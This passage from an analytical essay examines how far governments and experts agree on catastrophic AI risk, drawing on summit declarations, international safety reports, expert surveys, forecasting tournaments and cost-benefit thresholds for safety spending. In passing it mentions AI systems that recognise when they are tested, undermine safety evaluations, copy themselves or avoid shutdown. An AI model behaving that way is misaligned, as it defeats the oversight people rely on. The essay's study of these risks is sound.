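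## Consensus documents backed by governments

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union declared that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Scientists later wrote two series of reports with governments' backing, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus. None of these texts includes a count of how many experts agree with it.

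Survey organisers fix the wording and count how many people agree with it, whereas negotiators of a consensus document change the wording until nobody who could block it still objects. Their unanimity is therefore not very informative. Readers learn more from how strong the final wording is and who could have weakened it.

### The Bletchley Declaration

By choosing which countries to invite to its AI summit at Bletchley Park, the British government determined which could agree to the summit's declaration. Those that agreed included the United States, China, India, Saudi Arabia, Kenya and Ukraine. New Zealand joined a year later.

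In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, the parties attributed the most serious risks to deliberate misuse or to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They did not define "catastrophic", estimate how likely such harm was, or mention extinction. But they called it "especially urgent" to understand the risks and how to address them. Governments therefore reached agreement on priority five months after the one-sentence statement.

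The parties agreed on much less about what to do, and a government could accept all of it without planning new laws. They used "where appropriate" or "as appropriate" five times, for example when they resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks of the most advanced AI. They also allowed each country to classify risks according to its "national circumstances". Their firmest commitments were to meet again and to support an international network of safety research.

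The declaration has no reservations or dissenting notes, so a government with doubts had to accept the wording or stay out. Readers cannot tell which government asked for which qualification. Governments can accept the same sentence without believing the same thing, so the text cannot establish the "shared consensus on the opportunities and risks of AI" that the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) says the countries recognised.

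### Why omissions are weak evidence

The declaration doesn't mention extinction, but this is hardly evidence that the governments had ruled it out. One reluctant party could have kept the word out, or nobody may have proposed it. Suppose 29 parties negotiate a text and any one of them can strike out a sentence. If each has a 5% chance of striking out a particular true sentence, and they decide independently, the sentence has only a 23% chance of surviving (0.95²⁹). Governments often object in blocs, which would improve its chances, but a true and important sentence could still easily be left out.

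The 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which the United States and China both signed, states that the most capable AI models have the potential to cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Both countries had leading AI companies, and talk of catastrophe could strengthen the case for restricting them. Any government that thought the idea absurd therefore had a reason to ask for "catastrophic" to be removed. Because the word stayed in, it is better evidence of agreement than wording that no government had a reason to oppose.

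Still, the declaration shows only that 29 parties were willing to say the harm was possible, not that any of them expected it. A government gives up little by admitting that a harm is possible, and diplomats may accept one sentence to get another they care about more.

### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at Bletchley also supported a scientific report on AI risks, and the UK government (2025) commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it. For the first edition, he appointed the writers and made the final decisions on scope and wording, under the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures*. Governments nominated only an advisory panel. For the January 2025 edition, the panel's members came from 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries).

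*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition, describes the panel's role as "technical feedback only" and says that the writers jointly had full discretion, so a reluctant government could not strike out a sentence. The United States had a panel member in 2025 but is missing, without explanation, from the 29 countries listed in 2026. If every government had needed to approve the text, the absence of the United States might have delayed or stopped the report. The writers could continue without it, but their report may now have less influence in the country where companies develop most of the leading models.

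When no party has a veto, the text is less likely to be limited to what the most reluctant one will accept, but it depends more on who writes it. Bengio, the chair, is one of the most prominent scientists to warn of extinction, and a chair with the opposite view might have picked other writers. However, the senior advisers to both editions include Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the essay attacking the one-sentence statement, as well as Hinton and Russell, who signed the statement. Reviewers from the leading AI companies also commented on drafts.

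Being listed as a contributor to the *International AI Safety Report* does not show that an expert agrees with its text. The 2025 edition (Bengio, 2025) includes a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of its chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any government. The 2026 edition states only that it does not "necessarily" represent their views. A newspaper that claims "100 experts agree" with a sentence in the report is therefore claiming more than the experts did. The 2026 edition does attribute one belief to all its contributors, that "constructive and transparent scientific discourse on AI is necessary".

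### How the 2026 report describes disagreement

According to the UK government's procedural notice *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the report should set out where and why experts disagree. Contributors should try to reach a consensus, and the report can note any dissenting views that remain.

Bengio et al. use "loss of control" only for cases where regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly, and write that expert opinion on its likelihood "varies greatly". Some experts dismiss such scenarios as "implausible". Others think them likely enough to "merit attention due to their high potential severity", though not necessarily probable.

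The document traces the dispute to disagreements about what future AI systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to undermine human control, and where people will deploy them. Some sceptics doubt that AI systems will ever have the necessary abilities. Others expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. This explanation is more useful than only reporting that experts disagree, because readers can work out what evidence might change each side's mind. But "some" and "others" could mean almost any proportion of experts. The AI Impacts surveys do provide numbers, despite their problems with non-response.

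Bengio and colleagues write that AI progress by 2030 could plausibly "range from stagnation to rapid improvement to levels that exceed human cognitive performance". They present four scenarios from the OECD. In the first, progress levels off, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1960. In the last, AI systems match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and pursue broad goals on their own. They call all four plausible but give no probabilities, and see "little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely".

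Almost any informed reader could accept this, including people who disagree about nearly every AI policy. The range is too wide for a government to know which future to expect, but it does support the advice to prepare for several.

The writers' firmer claims are more informative, but they date quickly. Using evidence published before December 2025, they judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities to cause loss of control. By July 2026, in the second edition of the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) described capabilities and behaviour that undermine control as "now a major challenge to safety testing in practice". Both statements can be true, because a system can undermine a safety test without being able to escape human control permanently. But anyone citing the earlier judgement as a description of today's systems should check whether it still holds.

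The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the writers dropped these topics in 2026 to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems. The change is not evidence that these harms became less serious. Both editions also deliberately omit policy recommendations. Speaking for himself in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio said that an international agreement was in countries' "rational interest". The report doesn't include this view because of the terms he worked under.

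### A comparison with the climate panel

The UK government drew on similar bodies for the report's principles, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research since 1988. The report and the IPCC have the same basic purpose but different processes for settling the text.

| | Climate panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To assess published research without prescribing policy | The same |
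| Who chooses the writers | An elected group of scientists, from lists of nominees | The chair |
| Who approves the wording | Governments, line by line, for the summary | The writers and the chair |
| How the writers express uncertainty | Fixed scales of confidence and likelihood | Ordinary words such as "plausible" |
| Time between main reports | Usually five to eight years | About one year |

Government delegates approve the climate panel's summaries for policymakers line by line, while scientists check that no change contradicts the full report. A determined government can weaken a sentence this way, but governments later find it hard to disown a finding that their own delegates approved. No government has approved the wording of the AI report in this way, so ministers can ignore it more easily. Researchers have also measured agreement among climate scientists directly, so nobody has to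 infer it from a negotiated summary.

On the climate panel's scale, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. The panel rates confidence separately, based on the quality of the evidence and how far it agrees. Without a fixed scale in the AI report, one reader may take "plausible" to mean 2% and another 40%. Its writers could have graded the evidence, for instance by stating high confidence that models sometimes recognise when someone is testing them, and low confidence in any date for dangerous capabilities. A fixed probability scale would not have settled the dispute over loss of control, because the writers could not have chosen one percentage to represent experts who disagree.

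The IPCC's procedure for climate reports would probably be too slow for AI. An October 2025 update to the International AI Safety Report, published nine months after the first edition, argued that even an annual report could not keep pace with the field.

In *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, proposed an option between the two procedures. A council could revise a UN report on AI, but each amendment would need a two-thirds majority. In a council of 29 members, 20 would have to support a change, so no single government could strike out a sentence. The council would try to approve the final report by consensus and fall back on a two-thirds vote if that failed.

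The UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, released a preliminary report in July 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act. Governments could accept that warning and still disagree about how much evidence is enough to justify acting.

### The Singapore Consensus and agreement on research

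Singapore organised a conference in April 2025 for more than 100 people from 11 countries. A committee of eight scientists, including Bengio, Russell and two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, drafted *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) and revised it over several rounds of comments from the participants. It states that the contributors express their own views, not necessarily those of their employers.

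For the second edition, all eight scientists joined a steering committee of 14, and participants from 13 countries met in May 2026. The contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and of the Chinese companies Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance.

The Singapore Consensus aimed to bring together "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers". This approach tends to leave out disagreement, which the International AI Safety Report does describe. The Singapore text shows which research remained after the comments, but not which proposals failed or how many people opposed them.

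Both editions cover only technical research. The second has priorities in seven areas, from cyberattacks and biological weapons to child safety, mental health and loss of control. Much of the proposed research would measure the risks, and people who disagree about a risk have good reason to want it measured. For example, a researcher who thinks loss of control very unlikely can still want tests that detect whether a model is hiding its abilities, because hidden abilities would also make ordinary safety tests unreliable. The Singapore documents therefore mainly show agreement on which research to do, and they contain no shared estimate of how much risk there is.

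The second edition does include some claims about risk, such as that "a major, AI-enabled biological attack may be possible within months or years". But "may be possible" is not a probability, and the document records no vote on the sentence, so it would be wrong to report that more than 100 experts forecast such an attack.

The writers also call for more investment in safety research and stronger incentives for companies to adopt good practices, although they say theirs is "not a policy document". The call for investment resembles what seven in ten respondents to the AI Impacts surveys wanted, but it comes from people who chose to attend a conference on AI safety.

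The list is also long for a set of priorities. The first edition drew on more than a dozen earlier research agendas, and neither edition divides a budget between the topics. Participants can add a colleague's topic more easily than they can cut one. Like the experts who endorsed nearly all of Schuett and colleagues' 50 safety practices, they did not have to say what they would give up.

The choice of subject also made it easier for rivals to agree. Song and colleagues look for "areas of mutual interest", research that competitors can share because it gives none of them much of an advantage. They compare it to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. Companies and countries that agree on such research might still refuse to share anything that would make them lose their lead. But the lists are good evidence that researchers in both the United States and China consider loss of control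 a legitimate subject for research, because participants who thought it was science fiction could have argued for leaving it out.

The Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report don't independently confirm each other. The Singapore Consensus used the report as a starting point, and Bengio helped lead both. Four of the 14 members of the 2026 Singapore committee, and two of its three lead writers, also contributed to that year's International AI Safety Report. A mistake that appears in both documents may well have come from the same people.

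## How far experts differ on the probability of catastrophe

In 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or disempowerment. Their answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). In the December 2024 round, about half gave less than 10% and a quarter gave at least 25%. At least 70% in both rounds wanted more safety research, so researchers agree far more that reducing the risk should be a priority than on how large it is.

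### What AI Impacts asked and what researchers answered

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", using one of three questions assigned at random. The general question named "future AI advances" as the cause, and the control question named "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year question was the general question limited to the next century. The 2024 figures below come from Portfolio and SMARTmania.

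| Question | Round | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2022 | 149 | 15.7% | 5% |
| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| General | 2024 | not in the press reports | 18.3% | 10% |
| Control | 2022 | 162 | 20.5% | 10% |
| Control | 2023 | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| All three combined | 2024 | 1,489 | 18.2% | 10% |

The answers to the control question seem inconsistent with the answers to the general one. If humanity dies out because people cannot control AI, then AI advances have caused extinction, so the general question should get an answer at least as high. In both 2022 and 2023 it got a lower one. The gap between the 2023 means is 3.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.2 (√(23² ÷ 1,321 + 26² ÷ 661), where 23 and 26 are the standard deviations), so chance is an unlikely explanation. Each respondent saw only one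 version, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. Perhaps naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. The difference in wording changed the average by about a fifth, so a gap of two or three points between surveys is weak evidence of a difference in opinion.

The median for the general question doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose by only two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their minds. Across the three wordings, 51% of the 2024 respondents gave at least 10%, and if that share had been two points lower, the combined median would have been below 10%.

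Nearly all the 2023 respondents also answered a broader question. It asked them to imagine machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst category was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%, and one respondent in ten gave it 25% or more. Respondents may have given lower figures because they had to leave room for other outcomes. The mean for this question fell from 14% in 2022, while the general question's mean hardly changed.

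About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

None of these questions asked about extinction alone. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace writes that some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments, and that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability they gave. She warns that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead. A researcher who gave 10% may have been thinking mostly of a world where people survive but no longer decide anything important.

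### Why "the experts say 10%" misreports the answers

If five researchers answered 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65%, their answers would have a median of 5% and a mean of 16%, almost exactly the figures for the general question in 2023. The 65% answer contributes 13 percentage points to that mean. If that researcher answered 15% instead, the mean would fall to 6% and the median would stay at 5%.

The survey answers were similarly lopsided. Half the respondents to the general question answered 5% or less, but the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, so at least a quarter of respondents answered 19% or more.

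The mean is useful to someone who has no idea which expert to trust, because it equals the risk they would face, on average, if they believed one chosen at random. The median is less affected by careless or extreme answers. Neither shows whether the experts agree. The median of a hundred researchers' answers would be 10% if they all said 10%, but also if 49 said 0.1%, two said 10% and 49 said 60%. Scientific American wrote that half of the respondents to the 2023 survey predicted a probability of 5% or more, which is accurate and hardly longer than "the experts say 5%".

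Individual estimates that circulated in 2026 are even harder to combine. Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI at Anthropic, put the chance above 10% over the same period, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation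 or coordinated slowdown.

A 10% risk within ten years is much more alarming than a 10% risk at any time in the future. Williams's figure of 70% assumes no regulation or slowdown. If he thought there was an even chance of one or the other, and that it would remove the danger completely, his overall estimate would be 35%. The people who volunteer such numbers in interviews are also not a representative sample of the field. LeCun, who puts the risk below 1%, is at least as eminent as most of them.

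Some news reports put matching probabilities side by side even though they refer to different disasters. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* followed Hinton's 10% with a 10% estimate from "more than 270" experts, taken from the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. That study's threshold for a catastrophe, as NDTV explained, was far below extinction, at a million deaths, or about one in 8,000 of the world's people.

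Language models also produce the 10% figure. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the general AI Impacts question. This adds little evidence about the risk. The models learned from text in which people repeat and discuss such estimates, so they may only be repeating them.

### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament to find out whether experts would agree if they had time, incentives and people to debate with. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. Karger and colleagues (2023) published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks*.

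Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams made up of only superforecasters or only experts, and later in mixed teams. Finally, each team read another team's written reasoning. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout. A prize for a correct forecast about the year 2100 would not motivate anyone today, so the organisers also asked participants to predict one another's forecasts and rewarded accurate predictions. They rewarded persuasive explanations as well.

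In the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Extinction was defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive. For a catastrophe in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the experts' median was 12% and the superforecasters' was about 2%. The experts' 3% is compatible with the 5% in the AI Impacts survey, because the survey question also covered disempowerment and set no deadline.

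The medians don't show most of the disagreement here either. Seven participants gave extinction from AI a probability of exactly zero. Among the rest, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%, almost 400,000 times as high.

Months of argument barely changed either group's estimates. Participants exchanged millions of words, and Karger and colleagues found it puzzling that people with an incentive to persuade one another had not converged. If the experts had simply known facts that the superforecasters did not, sharing them should have raised the superforecasters' estimates, and if the superforecasters had only reasoned more carefully, the experts' estimates should have fallen. Each group may instead have had a reason to discount the other's views. Superforecasters could think that people who choose to study AI risk were already worried about it, and experts could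 think that a good record of forecasting elections and oil prices is weak evidence of skill at forecasting a technology without precedent.

In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had put the chance of an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts had put it at 8.6%. An AI system reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less on AI, but participants who did better on the short-term questions did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of extinction, so the check could not show which estimate of the risk to believe.

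### What the two sides disagree about

For a follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg and colleagues at the institute recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and discussing why they disagreed. At the end, the median worried participant still gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%.

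The team looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether, before 2030, independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Based on participants' forecasts of how their own views would change, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average. The evidence both sides expected to see within a few years therefore could not settle much of the dispute.

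The two groups were much closer over a longer period. Asked about the next thousand years, the worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, that AI would cause either an existential catastrophe or a severe fall in human wellbeing. These figures are not directly comparable with those for the shorter period, because the two questions cover different outcomes. But many of the sceptics evidently thought powerful AI could do harm, though they expected it to arrive more slowly and thought people would have time to respond.

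Interviews with AI researchers point to a similar dispute about speed. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees agreed that AI systems might one day improve themselves repeatedly, but disagreed about when. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at companies.

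Severin Field, who led those interviews, had earlier surveyed 111 people for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI). He mostly invited people who had published at NeurIPS, along with doctoral students, some LinkedIn contacts and participants in an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

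Field found two clusters of beliefs. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that humans can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that the catastrophic risks are overstated. People in the second see AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent, expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and want general AI built later or never.

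These clusters are patterns of correlation, and some experts fall between them. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and a correlation of 0.25 means that one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The clusters also overlap on whether the risks deserve concern. In the whole sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks "are generally overstated" and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both.

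Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety research. A third of his respondents had at most heard of the alignment problem, and 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction about shared sub-goals. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21% "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but in the results section he gives 21% as the share who knew the idea well or fairly well.) Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves), 15% thought we could always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

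The explanation is plausible but weaker than it looks. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Part of the correlation may come from safety researchers, who knew the terms and were by far the most worried, although there were at most about ten of them.

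Field also directly tested whether reading about AI risk changes opinions. He gave each participant one of four passages at random. Three were warnings by Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article on AI that did not mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people, about 22 per passage, reached the last part of the survey after the reading, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. A few minutes of reading also gives people much less knowledge than working in a field does. The tournament is better evidence on this point, because the superforecasters heard the experts' arguments for months and were not persuaded.

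Many AI researchers think instead that the people worried about AI are the uninformed ones. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55% attributed people's concerns about future risks to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

### Percentages, odds and the meaning of 5%

If a survey asks for a percentage, someone who thinks an event has a one-in-a-million chance has to write 0.0001%. She may not bother, or may not know how many zeros to use. If the survey instead asks for odds in the form "1 in X", one in a million is as easy to write as one in ten.

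Karger and colleagues tested whether the format of the question affects people's estimates, using a separate group of college graduates. Some gave the risk of extinction from AI as a percentage. Others first saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The second group's estimates were lower by a factor of almost a million. A change of that size would turn 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million.

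The experiment cannot separate the effect of the odds format from that of the examples, because Karger and colleagues changed both at once. The lower answers therefore do not necessarily reflect what people really believed. Someone who has just read about lightning may pick a similar number because it is the only guide available. If the examples had been common misfortunes, such as one with a 1-in-10 chance, the answers might have been much higher. The experiment shows that many people have no settled number in mind for an event like this and build one from whatever information is in the question.

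Critics have used the result to argue that AI researchers who say 5% really mean "very unlikely", perhaps 0.01% or less. Grace replies that a researcher whose real estimate was 0.0001%, and who felt obliged to give a whole number, would write 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see how he would get to 5%. Many respondents also gave 10%, 50% or more. Grace argues that if 5% means less than 1%, it is unclear what those answers mean, since it would be odd for many researchers to hold beliefs above 10% and few to hold beliefs around 5%. She accepts that many of the 0% and 1% answers may stand for tiny fractions, but correcting them would leave the median unchanged and the mean almost unchanged.

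She also notes that, as far as she knows, researchers have observed the effect only once. If thinking about other rare events made people cut their estimates so sharply, those who had thought most about advanced AI should already have lowered theirs. In the AI Impacts survey, their estimates were similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents.

Her point about rounding is convincing, but her point about people who have thought more is less so, because fear of AI may be why they thought about it. Neither point rules out that some people say 5% to mean that they consider something unlikely but would not dismiss it. They might express the same doubt as 2% or 15% on another day.

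The tournament gives Grace some support that she does not mention. Its AI experts spent months making forecasts, many of them about very rare events, and defended their numbers to people trained in probability. Their median for extinction was still 3%, which is very unlikely to have been a careless guess. The superforecasters' 0.38% was much lower, but about 75,000 times higher than 1 in 20 million.

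Surveys that use words instead of numbers avoid the problem of zeros, but the same word can mean different probabilities to different respondents. According to Playtech, 30% of respondents in the Cybernews poll of October 2026 called it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33% called it somewhat plausible. A researcher who would have written 5% could reasonably have chosen either of those answers or a lower one, so the poll cannot be converted into probabilities or compared with the AI Impacts figures.

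A better test would ask AI researchers themselves to answer in odds, showing some of them examples of rare events, some examples of common events, and some no examples. If the median stayed near 1 in 20 in all three groups, the claim that 5% just means "very unlikely" would be hard to defend. If the median shifted with the examples, the surveys would still show that many researchers don't rule out catastrophe, but we would learn very little from the percentages about how likely they think it is.

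## Why people who disagree on the probability can agree on the priority

Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.4% and a pessimist puts it at 30%. Both can support a billion-dollar research programme, because it may be worth the money at either probability, and still disagree about a slowdown costing $2 trillion. Real estimates differ at least this widely. Weighing costs against benefits can therefore explain much of why most researchers want more safety research but disagree about the pace of AI progress.

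### The threshold

Let p be the probability of catastrophe if nobody makes an extra effort, r the fraction of that risk the effort would remove, and L the loss if the catastrophe happens. The effort lowers the probability by p × r, so on average it prevents a loss of p × r × L. If it costs c, it is worth making when p × r × L is greater than c, which means when p is greater than p* = c/(r × L).

The numbers in the next table are invented. In this example, L is $8 × 10¹⁵, or $1 million for each of 8 billion people.

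| | Research programme | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Cost (c) | $1 billion | $2 trillion |
| Share of the risk removed (r) | 0.1% | 2% |
| Threshold (p*) | 0.0125% | 1.25% |
| Average loss prevented if p = 0.4% | $32 billion | $640 billion |
| Average loss prevented if p = 30% | $2.4 trillion | $48 trillion |

The sceptic and the pessimist both support the research, because both their estimates are above its threshold of 0.0125%. They disagree about the slowdown because its threshold lies between their estimates. The sceptic can believe the danger is real and still oppose the slowdown, because it would cost $2 trillion and, by her estimate, prevent an average loss of $640 billion.

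Not everyone would support even the research on these grounds. A few participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament would have considered a probability of one in a million too high, and at that probability the programme would prevent an average loss of only $8 million.

The thresholds also depend heavily on r and L. If the research removed 0.001% of the risk instead of 0.1%, its threshold would rise to 1.25% and the sceptic would oppose it. If L were ten times larger, which is closer to the value American agencies put on a life, the slowdown's threshold would fall to 0.125% and she would support both measures.

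People with the same p can therefore disagree about a measure because they expect different results from it. Someone who expects a slowdown to help the least careful developers catch up may think it would increase the risk. For that person r is negative, so a higher p gives them more reason to oppose the slowdown.

### What economists have calculated

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) makes a more careful version of this calculation for the United States. It imagines a person who cares only about her own life and faces a single 1% risk of extinction at the end of the next decade. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's national income would remove half of the removable part. If her life is valued at about $10 million, in line with American estimates, she should want the country to spend 15.8% of its income each year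 of the decade on reducing the risk.

If the risk is 0.5%, the best share to spend is 8.3%, and at 2% it is 23.2%. At 0.1% it is zero. Jones's approximate formula puts the threshold for spending anything at about a third of 1%. People who estimate the risk at 0.5% and people who estimate it at 2% can therefore agree that spending should rise a great deal from almost nothing, even though their ideal budgets differ by a factor of almost three.

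The result is less secure than these large shares make it seem. Jones ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk between 0% and 2% along with the other assumptions. The best amount to spend was at least 1% of national income in 65% of them, but it was zero in a third, mostly when the risk was low and spending was ineffective. A respondent who tells AI Impacts that safety research already has enough priority may believe that both conditions hold.

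In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider a set of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume these measures would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Counting only American lives, valuing each at $7 million and steeply discounting later benefits, they estimate that this reduction is worth $646 billion.

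Shulman and Thornley start from a total risk of about 1.85% over the decade. If the measures removed the same share of a smaller risk, they would break even at a total risk of about 1.1%. Shulman and Thornley consider their assumptions deliberately cautious. Under the ones they find more reasonable, the benefits are over 20 times the costs and the break-even risk is about 0.09%. So the break-even risk for one set of measures can change more than tenfold with the assumptions, even when the formula stays the same.

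Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask whether a planner acting for humanity should allow AI that could replace all human labour. Economic growth is 1.75% a year without such AI and might reach 30% with it, but the AI also brings some chance of immediate extinction. How much risk the planner should accept depends mainly on θ, a measure of risk aversion. When θ is above 1, extra wealth can do only a limited amount of good, so even enormous riches cannot make up for a modest chance of extinction.

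With a discount rate of 3%, the planner would accept a 45% chance of extinction if θ is 1, but only 0.28% if θ is 1.5 and about 0.001% if θ is 2. (The paper's text gives 0.0028% for the middle case, but its table gives the proportion 0.0028, which is 0.28%.) Two people who both put the risk at 5% could therefore disagree about whether to build such AI. Growiec and Prettner find that paying to reduce the risk is worthwhile across a much wider range of assumptions, including those under which the planner would accept the risk.

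### Other reasons to answer "more"

Ordinary harms alone can justify more safety research. If fraud, biased hiring software and faulty medical advice from AI cost the world $100 billion a year, and the billion-dollar programme prevented 2% of this, it would pay for itself within six months.

Others may answer "more" because they think society spends very little on the problem now. The first researchers in a neglected field can take the easiest and most valuable projects, so r is higher for the next billion dollars than for later spending. In Jones's model, once spending has removed two-thirds of the removable risk, another dollar removes only a third as much as the first did. Shulman and Thornley mention $20 million in US National Science Foundation grants for AI safety research, and suggest that the government could spend up to $10 billion on AI safety and governance over a decade.

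Research can also be valuable because it helps people decide what to do next. Suppose a study could show for certain whether the probability of catastrophe is 5% or zero. Anna thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it is 5%, so her overall estimate is 1% and she opposes the slowdown in the table. If the study showed that the probability was 5%, she would support the slowdown, which would be worth $6 trillion more than it cost. A one-in-five chance of that gain makes the study worth $1.2 trillion to her.

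Ben thinks there is a 40% chance that the probability is 5%. His overall estimate is 2%, so he already supports the slowdown. He therefore gives the study a 60% chance of showing that the slowdown is unnecessary and saving $2 trillion, which makes the study worth $1.2 trillion to him as well. They would pay the same for the study even though they disagree about the slowdown.

No real study would be as decisive as the one in the example, and the Forecasting Research Institute's search for cruxes found nothing close to it. But even a 1% chance of an answer that clear would be worth $12 billion to both Anna and Ben.

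The simplest reason may be that the AI Impacts question doesn't mention any budget that would have to be cut. A respondent who therefore treats the cost c as zero has a threshold of zero, so she will answer "more" if she thinks there is any risk at all and that research would reduce it.

### How little "more" reveals about p

People can answer "more" for so many reasons that the answer is weak evidence of how high they think the risk is. Take a hypothetical group of 200 researchers, half of whom put the probability of catastrophe above 1% and half below. Suppose that 90% of the higher group and 60% of the lower group want more safety research. Then 75% of all 200 would answer "more", which is not far from the share in the real surveys.

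Of the 150 researchers who answer "more", 90 put the risk above 1%. Learning that a researcher answered "more" therefore raises the chance that she puts the risk above 1% from 50% to only 60%. Learning that she did not is more informative. It lowers the chance to 20%, because only 10 of the remaining 50 researchers put the risk above 1%.

People's views on the pace of AI progress might reveal more about how likely they think the risk is. Suppose a group is split evenly between people who put the risk above 1% and people who put it below. If half of the first group and a fifth of the second wanted slower progress, 35% of the whole group would want it, about the same as in the 2023 survey. Of the people who wanted slower progress, 71% would put the risk above 1%.

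Anyone with the individual answers to the 2023 survey could replace the invented percentages with real ones by comparing each respondent's answer on safety research with the probability they gave for extremely bad outcomes. Until someone does, there is no evidence for a headline that treats support for safety research as a measure of fear.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

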